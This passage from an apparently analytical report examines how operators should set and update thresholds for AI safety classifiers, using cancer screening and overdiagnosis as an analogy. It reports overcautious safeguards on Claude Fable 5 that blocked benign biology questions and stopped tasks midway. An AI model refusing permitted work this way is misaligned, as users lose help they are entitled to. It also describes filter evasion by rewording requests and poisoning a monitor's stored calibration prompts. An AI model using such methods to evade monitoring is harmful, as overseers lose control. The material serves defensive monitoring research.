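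Misusers also change their behaviour in response to the filter. Some leave, but others reword their requests until they get through. If half of the 900 harmful conversations that the classifier used to catch now escape it, the flag rate falls from 1.09% to 1.04%. Applying the formula to the new flag rate gives half the previous base rate, so the correction would double the review threshold to about 2%, and the operator would relax its filter because attackers had learned to evade it.

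### Reviewers who rarely see harm

People's error rates also depend on the base rate. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 2025). Later studies found that radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

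People miss rare targets partly because they require more evidence before reporting them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), a meta-analysis of 62 results, found that this shift in required evidence grew roughly in proportion to the gap in prevalence, and was larger when people received feedback on their answers. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, after comparing 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

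In the running example, 8.3% of the conversations in the review queue are harmful. If reviewers missed 30% of them instead of 7%, they would find 630 of the 900 harmful conversations instead of 837. The problem could be worse in an audit of unflagged traffic, where only about one conversation in 9,900 is harmful. Harms that reviewers overlook there make the classifier's recall look better than it is. The size of the effect is uncertain because few studies in the meta-analysis tested prevalences below 1%, and reading a conversation differs from searching a picture.

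The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempted remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped was giving people short bursts of searches with feedback in which targets were common, and this also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra images known to contain cancer was no better than having each image screened twice. Adding known harmful conversations to a review queue is a good way to measure how many harms reviewers miss, but it may not reduce that number.

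### Updates to the underlying model

A threshold can also become unsuitable when the traffic stays the same. Probes such as those tested on Gemini take a language model's internal activations as input, so an update to that model changes the probe's input. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied what happens if the developer keeps the old probe and threshold after such an update.

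Researchers trained probes on harmful and benign prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts. They replaced the underlying model with a later version and ran the same test prompts again. In 18 tests covering 16 updates of public models, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

The largest increase came from replacing the original version of Mistral-7B, an open model, with the version trained to follow instructions. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The update had raised the scores of benign prompts and spread them out, but harmful prompts still mostly scored higher. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 15.12% would mean about 151,000 false alarms per million conversations. The review queue would do more harm than good even if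 the classifier caught every harmful conversation.

In the one test where the false-alarm rate fell sharply, recall dropped from 74% to 37%. AUROC again barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is harder to notice because reviewers see fewer flags and users complain less.

AUROC is therefore a poor way to detect a change in the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim also tested probes at many layers within the models, and a rule based on a large drop in AUROC detected only 1.9% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Rerunning stored benign prompts through the new model and counting how many crossed the threshold detected 93.6% of those cases and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others.

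A simple repair is to recalculate the threshold from the new scores of 1,000 stored benign prompts. This brought the false-alarm rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine tests. It didn't always restore recall, which was 40% before the Mistral update and 35% at the new threshold afterward.

The stored prompts have to be protected from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is close to the tenth-highest score. An attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the collection can push the threshold above every benign prompt's score, and in the tests this cut recall below 2%.

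Using live traffic instead, and keeping the same share of it flagged, can lower recall when harmful prompts become more common. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share of traffic from 1% to 5% during the update, recall under this method fell to between 20% and 32%, because the number of harmful prompts grew while the number of flags stayed fixed.

These experiments don't show how often deployed probes fail. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the study assumed that the old probe and threshold were kept. Most of the failures came from turning a base model into one that follows instructions, which is a bigger change than a typical chatbot update. Of nine updates, mostly to models already trained to follow instructions, three caused a failure. That rate still justifies a check before every release, especially since the check needs only stored prompts.

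### When to change the threshold

Operators can monitor the flag rate continuously and label a sample of flags each week to estimate precision. The two figures together are more informative than either alone, as these variations on the running example show.

| Change | Flags per million | Precision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,890 | 8.3% | Keep the threshold |
| Harm becomes ten times as common | 18,900 | 48% | Lower the threshold |
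| The false-alarm rate doubles | 20,880 | 4.3% | Find the cause and reset the threshold |
| Harm becomes half as common | 10,445 | 4.3% | Raise the threshold |
| Half of the caught misusers learn to evade the classifier | 10,440 | 4.3% | Find the missed cases and retrain the classifier |

The last two rows look almost identical if you see only the flags. When harm seems to have become rarer, an operator should therefore audit unflagged conversations before raising the threshold.

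The most direct test of a threshold is to label the cases that score just above it. If the threshold is right, about 1 in 101 of those cases should be harmful at the review threshold, and about 1 in 6 at the suspension threshold. A higher share means the threshold is too high, and a lower share means it is too low. This test doesn't require calibrated scores or an estimate of the base rate.

For suspension, 300 labelled cases would contain about 50 harmful ones, give or take 13, which is precise enough to be useful. For review, 1,000 cases would contain only about ten harmful ones, which is consistent with any *k* from about 50 to 200. The test also can't detect harmful conversations that score far below the threshold.

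Small changes don't justify a new threshold. Saerens and colleagues found that correcting for a shift that hadn't happened slightly reduced accuracy, so they recommend running a statistical test first. Lipton and colleagues also advise correcting only when a shift is likely. On a large service, however, almost any change will be statistically significant, including a 3% rise in flags between one batch of a million conversations and the next. Even if an increase in harm caused the whole rise, the review threshold would only need to fall from 1% to about 0.7%.

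We think a doubling or halving of the base rate is a reasonable trigger. It would move the review threshold to 0.5% or 2%, the same range that results from disagreement about whether *k* should be 50 or 200. Severe harms may justify acting on a smaller change. A longer measurement period makes the estimate steadier but delays the response, so an operator might check common harms weekly and pool several months of data for rare ones.

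Planned changes should be tested before release. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (2026) recommends matching the amount of retesting to the size of the change. A new model of slide scanner requires full revalidation, while replacing a scanner with another of the same model may need only a check that the software's outputs remain stable.

For a guard model, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same stored prompts and compare their rates of missed harms and false alarms. The stored prompts should include harmful ones from every important category. Shire and Kim built updates that hid one category of harm from a probe while the overall AUROC and the scores of benign prompts looked normal. A check on labelled harmful prompts from that category revealed the loss.

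## Correct flags that prevent no harm, and what cancer screening shows about them

Even if an operator keeps its threshold up to date and measures both error rates carefully, its correct flags may prevent little harm. Screening healthy people for cancer has the same problem. Some of the cancers doctors find are real but would never have made the patient ill. Doctors call finding these cancers overdiagnosis.

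### How overdiagnosis differs from a false alarm

A false alarm ends when further tests find no cancer, but after an overdiagnosis, a biopsy confirms the cancer and the patient usually has treatment. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* explains that doctors can't tell at the time which cancers would have stayed harmless, so they manage them all alike. An overdiagnosed patient can't benefit, but may suffer from surgery, drugs and worry, and may find it harder to get life insurance.

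Overdiagnosis depends on the patient as well as the tumour. *Screening and overdiagnosis* includes among the overdiagnosed any patient who dies of something else before a cancer found by screening would have caused symptoms. A tumour that would cause symptoms in ten years is overdiagnosed in a man who has a fatal heart attack after five, but not in one who lives another twenty. Few members of the public understand the term. In *Survey of public definitions of the term 'overdiagnosis' in the UK*, only ten responses were consistent with its meaning, and one of those also mentioned false positives.

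Recall, precision and F1 all count detecting an overdiagnosed cancer as a success, because the test flagged a cancer and the patient had one. Suppose 200 people in a town have tumours that a pathologist would call cancer, and half of those tumours are harmless. Two tests each raise 100 false alarms.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cancers found | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless cancers found | 20 | 90 |
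| Recall | 50% | 85% |
| Precision | 50% | 63% |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Test 2 scores better than test 1 on every metric, yet it finds no more dangerous cancers and leads 70 more people to have treatment they don't need. Test 2 would also have the higher net benefit if the evaluator counted every confirmed cancer as a harm caught.

### Lead time and length bias

Survival after diagnosis is a misleading measure of screening. A man whose lung cancer is diagnosed from symptoms at 67 and kills him at 70 survives for three years after diagnosis. If a scan had found the tumour at 63 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but seven years after diagnosis. A group of such men would have a five-year survival rate of 0% without screening and 100% with it. The extra four years are called the lead time, and the false impression of benefit is called lead-time bias.

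Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours can be detected for longer before they cause symptoms. Suppose equal numbers of fast and slow tumours appear each year, and a scan can detect the fast ones for six months before symptoms and the slow ones for five years. A single round of scans will find ten slow tumours for every fast one. Patients whose cancers were found by screening will therefore live longer on average than those diagnosed after symptoms, even if treatment helps none of them.

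The Mayo Lung Project, which began in the 1970s, randomly assigned about 9,200 male smokers to frequent chest X-rays and sputum tests or to usual care. Patients in the screened group survived longer after diagnosis. But when Marcus and colleagues followed up the men in 2000, the death rate from lung cancer was 4.4 per 1,000 person-years in the screened group and 3.9 in the usual-care group. According to *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results*, Marcus and colleagues explained the longer survival by noting that the screened group had 46 more cancers by the end of the study, and that some of these were probably harmless or grew so slowly that the smokers would have died of something else first.

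A trial avoids both biases if it compares deaths among everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they had a diagnosis. To estimate overdiagnosis, researchers compare how many cancers are diagnosed in each group. As *Increased Early Cancer Diagnosis* explains, the screened group should have more at first, but the totals should be nearly equal once the other group's cancers have had time to cause symptoms. A lasting excess in the screened group suggests overdiagnosis.

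### Neuroblastoma in infants and thyroid cancer in South Korea

Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer that can be detected by testing a wet nappy for chemicals the tumour releases into the urine. Between 1989 and 1994, researchers offered this test to all of the roughly 477,000 babies born in Quebec. Screening about doubled the number of diagnoses. *Screening of Infants and Mortality Due to Neuroblastoma* (Woods et al., 2002) found that the Quebec children's death rate from neuroblastoma was 1.11 times that of unscreened children in Ontario, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.92.

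A larger German study offered the test to one-year-olds in six of 16 states, and nearly 1.5 million took part. *Neuroblastoma Screening at One Year of Age* (Schilling et al., 2002) compared them with 2.1 million children in the other states. Screening found 149 tumours, about ten per 100,000 children, but the most advanced disease was about as common in both groups (3.7 cases per 100,000 with screening against 3.8 without), and so were deaths (1.3 against 1.2). The paper estimated that seven children per 100,000 were overdiagnosed, or about 70% of those whose tumours the test found. Many neuroblastomas in infants shrink without treatment, while the dangerous ones often appear later or grow too fast for a single test to catch.

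Neither study randomised children, so differences between regions could have affected the results. Still, both found many more tumours and no fewer deaths, even though they took place on different continents and tested children at different ages.

After South Korea's government began a cancer screening programme in 1999, many clinics also offered a cheap ultrasound scan of the thyroid, a gland in the neck. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reported national trends in which the rate of diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times that in 1993, while the death rate had barely changed. Nearly all the patients had treatment, usually removal of the gland, which means taking hormones for life. About 11% of those who had surgery developed a disorder of calcium regulation, and 2% had paralysed vocal cords.

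It would be a remarkable coincidence if the fifteenfold rise were a real increase in dangerous cancers that better treatment offset, though trends can't rule this out. In addition, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year of a public warning by a group of doctors.

### Breast and prostate screening

Screening for breast and prostate cancer does seem to save lives, so the dispute is about how many people are overdiagnosed for each life saved. In 2012 the Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening, chaired by Michael Marmot, estimated the effects of inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50. Doctors would diagnose 681 cancers, of which 129 would be overdiagnosed, and screening would prevent 43 deaths, or one death for every three women overdiagnosed.

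The panel based its overdiagnosis estimate on three trials that didn't offer screening to the control group at the end, because overdiagnosed cancers in the control group would hide the excess in the screened group. The excess it estimated was 19% of the cancers diagnosed during the screening period but 11% of those diagnosed from the start of screening to the end of life. A Cochrane review by Gøtzsche and Jørgensen put overdiagnosis at about 30%, while a European working group thought 1% to 10% most plausible. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*, which uses "overdetection" instead of "overdiagnosis", stresses that lead time also contributes to the reduction in deaths, because it allows earlier treatment.

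The largest trial of repeated prostate cancer screening randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight European countries to be invited for a series of PSA tests or not. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results after a median of 23 years. The screened group had 13% fewer deaths from prostate cancer, or one fewer for every 456 men invited. It also had 30% more diagnoses, or 12 extra for each death prevented.

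Not all of those extra diagnoses are overdiagnoses, and the excess has been shrinking. *Screening for Prostate Cancer* reports that 8.2% of the screened men and 4.8% of the others had been diagnosed after nine years, an excess of 71%, and that one estimate put overdiagnosis near 50%. *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer* reports that the excess was 41% by 16 years.

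Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis*, argue that even 23 years of follow-up is too short, because half of the men had their last screening test within the previous eight years or so. They used a British trial that invited men to a single PSA test and then followed them for a median of 15 years. They estimated overdiagnosis by dividing the excess diagnoses in the invited group by the number of cancers the test had found. The estimate fell from about 80% after five years to 40% after ten and 11.7% after 15 (95% interval 0% to 26.7%), so a researcher who stopped at five years could have greatly overestimated overdiagnosis.

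Brentnall and colleagues then added the chance of dying from other causes. They estimated that 16% of cancers found by screening at age 50 would not otherwise have been diagnosed within 15 years, rising to 32% at age 70 and 58% at age 80. These figures could be too high if the excess keeps shrinking, or too low for programmes that repeat the test, since later rounds tend to find cancers at an earlier stage.

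Experts also disagree about whether the benefit of screening justifies the extra diagnoses and treatment. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data*, the surgeon Derek Rosario calculates that preventing about 1,560 deaths a year in Britain would mean diagnosing and treating about 18,000 men. Matthew Hobbs of the charity Prostate Cancer UK points out that the number of extra diagnoses per death prevented had fallen from 18 to 12. Both accept the trial result, but they disagree largely about how many extra diagnoses are acceptable to prevent one death.

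Rosario also notes that about half the men in each group had died, with no discernible difference in deaths from all causes. This is weak evidence against screening, because the reduction in prostate cancer deaths was 0.22 percentage points, and chance alone typically shifts the difference in total deaths by about 0.25 points in a trial of this size.

### A blood test for many cancers

The Galleri test checks the blood for traces of tumour DNA and predicts where in the body the cancer is. The NHS-Galleri trial, funded by the test's maker, GRAIL, took blood once a year for three years from people aged 50 and over in England. It randomly assigned 142,250 of them to have their blood tested or stored.

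The test did fairly well by the usual metrics. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of its 1,801 positive results were correct and that its false-alarm rate was 0.45%. The test detected 30.7% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of the blood sample. A positive result multiplied the odds of cancer by 69, compared with 90 for a flag in the running example.

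The trial nevertheless missed its main goal, which was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV, when they have usually spread. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports 706 such cancers in the tested group and 688 in the control group, across 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. The researchers had expected a fall of about 20%. Stage IV cancers fell by 14% (95% interval from a 26% fall to no change), but stage III cancers rose.

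The trial's designers chose to measure the number of late-stage cancers because, unlike the share of cancers found early, it doesn't improve when a test finds more harmless early cancers. In the third year, 62.8% of cancers in the tested group were at stage I or II, compared with 59.9% in the control group. Extra harmless cancers alone could produce this difference.

In the tested group, 3,637 people had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 3,400 in the control group. Sasieni and colleagues can't yet say how much of this difference of 237 is overdiagnosis and how much is lead time, but they think overdiagnosis is unlikely, partly because tumours that shed DNA into the blood tend to be aggressive. Brentnall's measure gives this view some support. The excess is 25% of the 937 cancers found after a positive test, with a margin of error from about 8% to 43%, even though half the participants had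 at most 17 months of follow-up after the last round. In the prostate trial, the figure was still about 80% after five years. Without screening, the cancers Galleri finds therefore seem likely to surface much sooner than those found in the prostate trial, though this doesn't show that finding them earlier saves lives.

The organisers of the NHS-Galleri trial emphasise a fall in diagnoses of stage IV cancers, the most advanced, which they put at 20% or more in the second and third rounds. The fall could be real, but the trial missed its main goal, and under its statistical plan formal testing stopped there. In The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*, one of the researchers behind an analysis of earlier screening trials says it is difficult to predict a fall in deaths from a fall in late-stage cancers when a test covers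 many types of cancer at once. GRAIL continues to defend the use of late-stage cancers as a measure.

*Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) quotes the editorial published with the results, which gives "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening. *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, reports that a committee advising the American drug regulator was split. The trial will compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final visits, but it is too small to reliably detect a difference.

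Researchers could use the stored blood to measure overdiagnosis more directly. Brentnall and colleagues describe the ideal study as one that screens people, hides the results and waits to see who becomes ill, which would be unethical. If researchers tested the control group's blood years later, they could count the people who tested positive but had never developed symptoms, without having hidden a known result from anyone.

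### Criteria for starting a screening programme

*Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, by J. M. G. Wilson and G. Jungner (World Health Organization, 1968), set out ten criteria that health services still use. The right-hand column adapts them to safety classifiers.

| Wilson and Jungner's criterion | Counterpart for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| The disease is an important health problem | The violations lead to serious or frequent harm |
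| An accepted treatment exists | The intervention prevents that harm |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Reviewers can handle the flags |
| The disease has a recognisable early stage | Warning signs appear before the harm is done |
| A suitable test exists | Error rates on live traffic are acceptable |
| The population accepts the test | Users accept the scanning |
| Doctors understand how the disease develops | The operator knows how often violations lead to harm |
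| Doctors agree on whom to treat | A written policy matches flags to interventions |
| The cost is reasonable relative to other medical spending | The same money wouldn't prevent more harm elsewhere |
| Case-finding is a continuing process | The operator keeps testing and updating the classifier |

Thyroid screening in South Korea had a cheap, popular test and plenty of surgeons, but it failed because most of the small tumours it found would never have become serious. Recall, precision and F1 help assess only the fifth criterion, whether the test is suitable.

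### From policy violations to harms

A pathologist's label describes cells, and a policy label describes what a request asks for or what an image shows. Neither label records what would have happened without an intervention. This report has so far called a conversation harmful if it breaks the policy, but many such conversations would have led to no harm without one.

Some people who ask how to make a bomb are curious, writing a thriller, or testing the filter. Others intend harm but would give up or fail. A flag on any of these conversations is correct under the policy, even though answering the question might have harmed nobody.

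Some blocked help is also available elsewhere, such as from a search engine, another company's chatbot or a model on the user's own computer. If a weaker model answers the flagged request, as with Fable 5's biology classifier, the flag prevents at most the harm that the stronger model's extra help would have caused.

A rise in correct flags therefore doesn't prove that harm has fallen. How closely a violation is tied to harm depends on the category. A threat sent to somebody, or a new sexual image of a real child, is harmful in itself, so blocking it prevents harm directly. A question about poisons leads to a poisoning only if several other steps follow, so blocking it may prevent no harm.

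Platforms can also make a version of the lead-time mistake. Meta, which owns Facebook, publishes the share of removed content that it found before any user reported it. This share may rise because software removes threats before their targets see them, or because it removes posts that nobody would have seen or minded.

Length bias also has a counterpart in safety classification. Suppose a classifier catches half of all harmful conversations and its misses are independent. It has a 99.9% chance of flagging a user who has ten such conversations, but only a 50% chance of flagging a user who gets the one answer they need in a single conversation. The flagged accounts will overrepresent persistent rule-breakers, who aren't necessarily the most dangerous users.

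### The running example if one correct flag in ten averts harm

Suppose three in ten of the harmful conversations in the running example would have led to real harm, and in two thirds of those the user could have got the same help elsewhere. Then only one correct flag in ten prevents harm. These numbers are invented, but one in ten isn't absurdly low. The UK panel estimated that breast screening prevented one death for every 16 cancers diagnosed.

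Suppose also that the operator assumed every correct flag averts harm when it set its exchange rates, which equate one averted harm with 100 needless reviews or five needless suspensions. A correct flag that averts no harm counts against a classifier as much as a false alarm. The table gives results per million conversations for the original classifier, A, and the stricter one, B, with net benefit measured in harms averted.

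| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 600 |
| Correct flags that avert harm | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Net benefit of review if every correct flag averts harm | +800 | +590 |
| Net benefit of review if one in ten does | −18 | +45 |
| Net benefit of suspension if every correct flag averts harm | −1,098 | +400 |
| Net benefit of suspension if one in ten does | −2,070 | −248 |

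Classifier A is no longer worth using for review, though its recall, precision and F1 are the same as before. It would break even if about 12% of its correct flags averted harm. Classifier B is still worth using for review, but no longer for suspension.

The thresholds also change. Reviewing ten conversations that certainly break the policy would prevent one harm, which is as bad as 100 needless reviews, but nine of the ten reviews would achieve nothing. Each correct flag therefore does as much good, on average, as avoiding 9.1 false alarms, so the review threshold rises from 1% to about 10%. Suspending ten certain violators would also prevent one harm, but that harm is only as bad as five needless suspensions, and nine of the ten suspensions would be needless. On these assumptions, automatic suspension would do more harm than good at any score, even with a perfect classifier.

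It may be too harsh to count suspending a rule-breaker as equally bad as suspending an innocent user. If correct flags that prevent no harm were counted as harmless, the net benefit would be −10 for A in review and −140 for B in suspension, so neither conclusion would change. But a perfect classifier would then be worth using for suspension. An operator whose *k* already allows for violations that lead to no harm should not discount for them again.

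These figures also hold only if the classifier catches dangerous and harmless violations equally well. If it caught 860 of the 900 conversations that would have led to no harm but only 40 of the 100 whose harm it could avert, its overall recall would still be 90%, but it would avert 40 harms instead of 90.

### Where the comparison with cancer breaks down

Unlike tumours, misusers can react to being screened. If a filter deterred half of them from trying, correct flags would fall from 900 to 450 and the classifier would seem less useful, even though harm had fallen. If misusers reworded their requests or moved to another service, correct flags would also fall, but harm would fall little or not at all. Flag counts can therefore understate a classifier's benefit as well as overstate it.

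Patients can weigh the benefits and risks of cancer screening and decline it, and the person who may benefit is also the one who may suffer unnecessary treatment. On a platform, an intervention burdens the flagged user but often benefits someone else. No operator would let someone planning a poisoning opt out of screening, so operators can't rely on consent to justify overdiagnosis. This makes appeals and milder interventions more important.

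Dangerous cancers eventually cause symptoms, and registries record them, but a chatbot's operator may never learn of a fraud or poisoning planned with the chatbot's help. If researchers compared confirmed cases on a platform with and without a classifier, the extra cases found with the classifier would include harms that would otherwise have happened unnoticed, as well as violations that would have led to no harm. The method used for cancer counts all the extra cases as overdiagnosis, so it would overstate overdiagnosis here.

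Platforms randomise product changes all the time and can enrol far more people than a medical trial, so randomisation is not the main obstacle. It is harder to find out what happened afterwards and to decide which harms it is acceptable to leave unblocked for the sake of a comparison.

### Outcome studies that a platform could run

An operator could randomise which conversations it reviews near the threshold, where people already disagree about whether to act. In the running example, it could review a random half of the conversations that score between 0.5% and 2%, then compare the two halves on later victim reports, confirmed fraud and police enquiries. This wouldn't measure the classifier's benefit at higher scores, where most of that benefit may lie.

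The size of the trial needed depends on how many harms the operator learns about. Suppose 100 conversations per million would lead to avoidable harm, the classifier averts 90 of those harms, and the operator learns of 1% of the harms that occur. A trial of the whole classifier would need a little over ten million conversations in each group to have a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. If the classifier averted only a quarter of the harms, the trial would need about 290 million in each group.

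Randomising individuals can give misleading results when users can warn each other about a filter or share ways around it. The British prostate trial randomised whole medical practices, and a platform could similarly introduce a classifier first in randomly chosen countries or communities. This design would also capture some of the deterrent effect.

An operator that doesn't want to withhold an intervention at random can compare users who scored just below an existing threshold with users who scored just above it. The two groups should be nearly alike except for the intervention, so a difference in later harm is reasonable evidence of the intervention's effect, though only for users near the threshold.

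An operator can also run a new classifier on stored conversations from before its launch and check what the flagged accounts did afterwards. This resembles testing the control group's stored blood. If few of the accounts later caused known harm, the classifier may be overdiagnosing, though some harms will have gone unnoticed. The operator would need a lawful basis for keeping and reading old conversations.

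Testers can check whether blocked help is available elsewhere by putting a sample of blocked requests to search engines and other public models. This takes days instead of years, but it shows only what a determined user could obtain, and some users would give up after the first refusal.

No operator should switch off a safeguard against help with weapons capable of mass killing for a random group of users, and attacks with such weapons are too rare to compare between groups anyway. Researchers can instead randomly assign volunteers to have access to a model or only to ordinary sources, then measure how well each group completes a harmless stand-in task. If the group with the model does much better, that would show that the model provides help worth blocking, but not how many of the blocked users would have used that help.

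## How the consequences of a flag change the threshold

A correct flag prevents harm only if the action it triggers works. The benefit *B* of acting on a harmful case and the cost *C* of acting on a benign one both depend on that action, while the classifier supplies only the probability that a case is harmful. An operator that replaces a refusal with a warning, or a suspension with a police report, therefore needs a new threshold even if the classifier and the traffic stay the same.

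### When an intervention only partly works

The exchange rate of *k* = 5 for automatic suspension holds only if suspending a harmful user prevents the harm. Suppose half of the suspended users open new accounts and continue the harm. Suspension then averts only half the harm, so *k* falls to 2.5 and the threshold, 1 ÷ (1 + *k*), rises from 16.7% to 28.6%. The net benefit of suspending users with the stricter classifier, B, falls from +400 to +100 harms averted per million conversations.

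New accounts can also reduce the cost of a false alarm. If wrongly suspended users came back just as easily, *C* would halve too, and the threshold would return to 16.7%. But innocent users probably have less reason than determined misusers to evade a ban, and many will appeal and wait. A fast appeals process reduces *C* more reliably. If it halved the average cost of a wrongful suspension without readmitting misusers, *k* would double to 10 and the threshold would fall to 9.1%.

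Operators can estimate how well suspension works by counting the suspended users who return. This count includes only detected returns, so the true number is probably higher.

### Putting reviewers between the flag and the suspension

Automatic suspension with the original classifier, A, has a net benefit of −1,098 per million conversations. Suppose reviewers instead read each flagged conversation and decide whether to suspend the user. They recognise 95% of the harmful conversations and uphold 2% of the false alarms.

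| Per million conversations | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by classifier A | 900 | 9,990 |
| Suspended after review | 855 | 200 |

The net benefit is now 855 − 200 ÷ 5, or about +815. If each of the 10,890 reviews counts as a loss of one hundredth of a caught harm, the reviews subtract 109 in total, which leaves about +706.

Adding reviewers also changes which classifier the operator should choose. B was better for automatic suspension, but with the same reviewers it reaches only about +550, because its threshold is stricter than A's and misses 300 more harmful conversations, which the reviewers never see. If suspension averts only half the harm, A and B are almost equal, at about +279 and +265.

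The operator now has two thresholds to set, as in Pauker and Kassirer's rule for doctors who can wait, test or treat. For a conversation with probability *p* of being harmful, review followed by a possible suspension is worth

0.95*p* − 0.02 × (1 − *p*) ÷ 5 − 0.01

The three terms in the value of review are the harm averted, the wrongful suspensions and the cost of the review. This value is positive when *p* is above about 1.5%. Suspending at once is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) ÷ 5, which is higher than the value of review only when *p* is above about 76%.

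| Decision | Threshold if suspension averts all the harm | Threshold if it averts half |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend automatically, with no reviewers available | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Send to a reviewer who can suspend | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Suspend without waiting for a reviewer | 76% | 84% |

These figures assume that a reviewer reads the conversation before the harm would happen. If the harm would happen within minutes, a review the next day is too late to prevent it, so the operator might temporarily suspend the account until the review.

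The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's. They probably aren't, because the benign conversations that a classifier wrongly flags tend to look harmful to people too. If reviewers wrongly upheld 10% of the false alarms instead of 2%, there would be about 1,000 wrongful suspensions and the net benefit would fall to about +546. It would reach zero if they wrongly upheld 37%. Reviewers may also defer to the flag. An operator can test for this by mixing unflagged conversations into the queue without labeling them as unflagged.

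### How many flags reviewers can handle

At three minutes each, 10,890 reviews take about 545 hours. If each reviewer read for six hours a day, a service with ten million conversations a day would need about 900 reviewers with classifier A and about 130 with classifier B. Classifier A would lead to 285 more correct suspensions per million conversations, each requiring about 33 extra reviews. That is worthwhile at the assumed cost of a review, but only if the operator can hire enough reviewers.

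When a team can review only a fixed number of conversations, reading one means leaving another unread. If the least suspicious conversation the team has time for is 5% likely to be harmful, the working threshold is 5%, even though weighing missed harms against false alarms alone would put it at 1.5%. The gap shows how much the operator would gain by hiring more reviewers.

More flags can also make each review worse. Suppose a lower threshold raises the number of harmful conversations in the queue from 900 to 920 and the number of benign ones from 9,990 to 20,000. If tired reviewers then recognise 90% of the harmful ones instead of 95%, they find 828 instead of 855. The harmful share of the queue also roughly halves, which can make reviewers miss more because of the effect of rarity on attention described earlier. An operator should therefore measure the reviewers' error rates again whenever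 it changes the classifier's threshold.

Some companies use a second model instead of people to review flagged traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes on anything related to cybersecurity. A language model then decides whether to block the conversation, based partly on the probe's output. Fatigue doesn't affect this second model, and it can stop an answer before the user sees it.

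### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of a false alarm

A milder intervention can justify a lower threshold, as it did with Fable 5. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it set a wider safety margin than for any earlier launch, and the classifiers flagged almost all questions about biology. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered the flagged questions instead, and the user was told. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

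Suppose catching a harmful request is worth 100 needless refusals (*k* = 100), which gives a threshold of 1%. If switching to the weaker model is a fifth as bad for a benign user as a refusal, *k* rises to 500 and the threshold falls to 0.2%. But the weaker model may still give a misuser some help. If the switch averts only 80% of the harm that a refusal would, *k* is 400 and the threshold is 0.25%. For cybersecurity, Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 with its safeguards is no more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8, so the switch removes the extra danger of the new model but not the danger that already existed.

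*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's programming interface refused flagged requests outright unless the developer had turned on the fallback. A refusal is more disruptive than a switch to the fallback, so a threshold that suited Anthropic's own apps was probably too low for developers who hadn't turned it on.

Stopping a task can do more harm than giving one bad answer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that both versions of Fable scored zero on tasks in one computer-use test whenever the safeguards intervened. Long tasks also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per request, a session of 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic's launch figure of fallbacks in under 5% of sessions could therefore describe a classifier that is rarely wrong about a single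 request but often interrupts people working on long projects.

Users complained from the start. When a writer at the newsletter Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", Fable 5 switched to a weaker model (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 couldn't explain a prion, a misfolded protein that causes disease, without handing over to the weaker model. It also reported that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) mentions sessions that stopped mid-task. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to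 depend less on Claude.

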